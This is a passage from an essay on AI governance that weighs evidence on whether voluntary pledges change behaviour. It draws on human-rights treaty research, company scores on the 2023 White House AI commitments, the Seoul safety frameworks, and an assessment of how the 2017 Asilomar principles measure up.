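Human-rights treaties are legally binding, but governments seldom punish each other for breaching them, so in practice the treaties resemble declarations without penalties. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) compared 166 countries over nearly forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified treaties generally had better records. But after she accounted for other influences, such as wealth, war and democracy, she found no treaty that was reliably associated with better practices, and several seemed to be associated with worse ones.

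Her proposed explanation applies well to corporate pledges. Governments can be "rewarded for positions rather than effects" when outsiders press them to join a treaty but hardly monitor what they do next. Joining then relieves the pressure to change. She acknowledged that countries with worse records might be more inclined to ratify, or that observers might learn more about abuses in countries that do.

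*Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* reports that 81% of the states that ratified the Convention against Torture violated it in the same year. One reported incident was enough to count as a violation, but 42% violated the convention systematically.

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons reached the more hopeful conclusion that ratifying treaties improves practices on average. She combined statistics with case studies of campaigns such as the one against torture in Chile. Her theory is that treaties work through people inside a country who use them to make demands, and that these people need both a motive and a chance of success. People in stable democracies have less motive because they already have most of the rights in question, while people in stable autocracies have a strong motive but little chance of success. She expected treaties to matter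 most in the countries in between, and found that they did.

This explains much of the disagreement with Hathaway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty improves practices by 3 points in 40 countries, and that practices worsen by 1 point in 120 others after ratification. The average change is zero, even though the treaty did a lot of good where people could use it. But Hathaway and Simmons also disagree on substance, because Hathaway's positive results were for full democracies, where Simmons expected little effect. *Justice Lost*, an article about the most repressive states, notes the same split in other research.

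Simmons also tested the idea that governments ratify treaties for the rewards. *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2012) describes her work with Richard Nielsen, which found virtually no sign that ratification attracted aid, trade or investment. They also searched 3,625 US State Department briefings and found that the department ignored ratifications in its public statements. These findings count against Hathaway's explanation, at least for rewards from abroad. But Asilomar's signatories got some public credit, from Kiley and the Future of Life Institute among others, so Hathaway's explanation may fit them better than it fits governments.

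In another experiment, Simmons asked American and Colombian students and academics whether their country should limit the abuse of detainees even if this made it harder to gather intelligence. A random half also read that their country had ratified a treaty against such abuse. The share answering "yes" rose from 56% to 67% in the United States and from 37% to 50% in Colombia. The respondents were unusually well informed, and answering a question is easier than putting pressure on a government. Still, the result suggests that a forgotten commitment can matter once somebody mentions it. Researchers could cheaply run a similar test for AI by asking OpenAI's customers or employees about skipped safety tests, after telling half of them that Altman had signed principle 5.

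### What companies did after promising the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined a year later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items. They gave a company credit for an item if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

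The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. xAI had not made the commitments. The first seven companies averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged about 45%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but this can't be right if 11 companies scored zero and only three got as much as two thirds.) Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed description of a company's defences could help someone steal the weights.

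The individual items make it possible to compare specific promises with vague ones.

| Item | Wording | Companies credited (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | Specific | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | Specific | 16 |
| Report unsuitable uses | Specific | 15 |
| Test models for every listed risk | Specific | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | Specific | 1 |
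| "Empower" trust and safety teams | Vague | 2 |
| Help citizens understand AI | Vague | 0 |

Specific wording didn't guarantee success, since the number of companies credited on each specific item ranged from 1 to 16. Cost and self-interest seem to have mattered more. For example, describing what a model can do is good advertising. Every company got credit for belonging to a forum because all of them had joined a government consortium, but only seven belonged to a forum that Wang and colleagues could credit with sharing information about risks.

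The political scientist George Downs and two co-authors argued in 1996 that high compliance with a treaty may only mean that the treaty requires little beyond what its members would have done anyway. Their warning applies to a perfect score for reporting capabilities.

Specific wording makes a failure visible. Anyone can ask a company whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and 15 companies had no public evidence of one. A commitment to protect children is less specific. Meta got credit for this because it worked with child-safety organisations, but another scorer could reasonably have denied it credit because encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Two scorers working separately agreed on only 76% of the 480 decisions, and ambiguous wording was a major reason for the disagreements.

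The scores measure what companies disclosed, and nobody took the same measurements before July 2023, so they can't show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report six months after making a commitment and explain what they changed because of it. Such reports would have been useful after Asilomar too.

### From Seoul to the safety frameworks

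The commitments from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 went further. Companies promised to publish a safety framework, to define in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risks below that level. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta.

The promise to publish a safety framework was the easiest of the Seoul summit commitments to check. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty companies that eventually signed had still not published one. The other twelve had, and several of them had no framework before the summit, so it may well have prompted some to write one.

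Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria for identifying, analysing, treating and governing risks, and gave them low scores. They thought this might be natural in a young field, but they also found the promises so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept its word.

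The Seoul promise not to build a model with intolerable risks was clear but potentially very expensive to keep, and it has fared worse. Several developers have since weakened their own promises to pause, and some added exceptions for when competitors are careless. A company could still claim to honor the Seoul text, because each company sets its own limits and can raise them.

Outsiders can't rely on even a precise framework unless they can see whether the company follows it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for hiring outsiders to check this, and reports that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to such reviews. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) goes further, recommending that auditors examine the whole company instead of single models, see non-public information, and update their findings as systems change. Auditors would also need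 something definite to audit, so the recommendation depends partly on laws that protect whistleblowers, assign liability for harm and make companies disclose more.

The Seoul commitments may have mattered most by giving legislators a basis for legislation. Legislators increasingly require companies to report their safety frameworks, as California did in SB 53. Simmons describes a similar process for treaties. Countries that ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights later wrote constitutions that resembled it more closely, which citizens could then rely on at home.

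### How the Asilomar text scores

Five conditions recur in this evidence. The text sets specific duties, it names who has them, outsiders can see whether that party complies, and a breach has consequences for that party. The fifth condition is a constituency, meaning people with both a reason to use the text and enough power to make their complaints matter. The table applies these conditions to the main cases, and some of the entries are debatable.

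| Text or programme | Specific duties | Named party | Outside monitoring | Cost for breach | Constituency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators' institute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fewer accident risks, according to Rees |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | Members improved no faster |
| Convention against Torture | Yes | Yes | Partly | Rarely | Depends on the country | Disputed; best where citizens can organise |
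| White House commitments, 2023 | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | 53% average score, cause unknown |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | 12 of 20 companies published a framework |
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | No clear effect on developers |

The Asilomar principles don't set specific duties. Even principle 5, the most usable of the 23, gives no number, date or action. The list partly meets the criterion of a named party, because principle 5 addresses teams that develop AI and the signatories' names are public. The text doesn't provide for monitoring. The Future of Life Institute began grading companies nearly eight years later, but not on these principles. As far as outsiders can see, nobody has faced consequences for a breach.

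The Asilomar Principles have had few backers, mainly California's legislature and the Future of Life Institute itself. A developer's engineers, customers, investors and regulators, who have the most influence over it, have relied on other texts.

Six cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially since the conditions tend to occur together. A government that is ready to punish breaches usually wants clear duties and inspectors too. The outcomes measured also vary, from emissions to published documents. Even so, Responsible Care had named members, a long list of practices and annual reports signed by chief executives, and showed no benefit to its members' record. The Asilomar principles had less of each, so it would be surprising if they had changed behaviour more.

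### Principles as a first step

Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that AI developers had adopted principles like those of medical ethics but lacked the conditions that make them effective in medicine. Doctors share the aim of improving the patient's health and have a duty to put the patient's interests first. They also have a long professional tradition and tested ways of turning principles into decisions, and courts and licensing boards can punish them. AI development had none of these in a comparable form, and a developer's employer may put profit or speed ahead of the user's welfare.

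Mittelstadt also warned that agreement on broad principles can hide deep disagreement about what they mean. Asilomar's 90% rule favored this kind of agreement.

The history of medicine also suggests, however, that principles can shape the response to a scandal they failed to prevent. The Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association adopted in 1964 to guide research with human subjects, carried no penalties. It didn't stop the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men with syphilis untreated until a journalist exposed the study in 1972. But when Congress passed a law on research ethics two years later, legislators could draw on existing ideas such as informed consent.

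Human rights law developed in a similar way. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 as a non-binding statement, and the two covenants that turned most of it into treaty law took effect in 1976. Hathaway, despite her doubts about treaties, allowed that a public commitment might help activists win gradual improvements over the long term. Defenders of the Asilomar principles can fairly point out that nine years is short by comparison, and that people usually agree on what to inspect before they agree on inspections.

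The defence holds for principles in general but is weaker for the Asilomar list. A first step matters if later work builds on it, but the laws and commitments that now bind or pressure AI developers drew mainly on other work. Twenty-eight years is also far too long to wait if AI research is already speeding up. The White House accord of September 2026 is a more promising first step by the standards in the table, because it names the companies and now has deadlines, though it still lacks a penalty.
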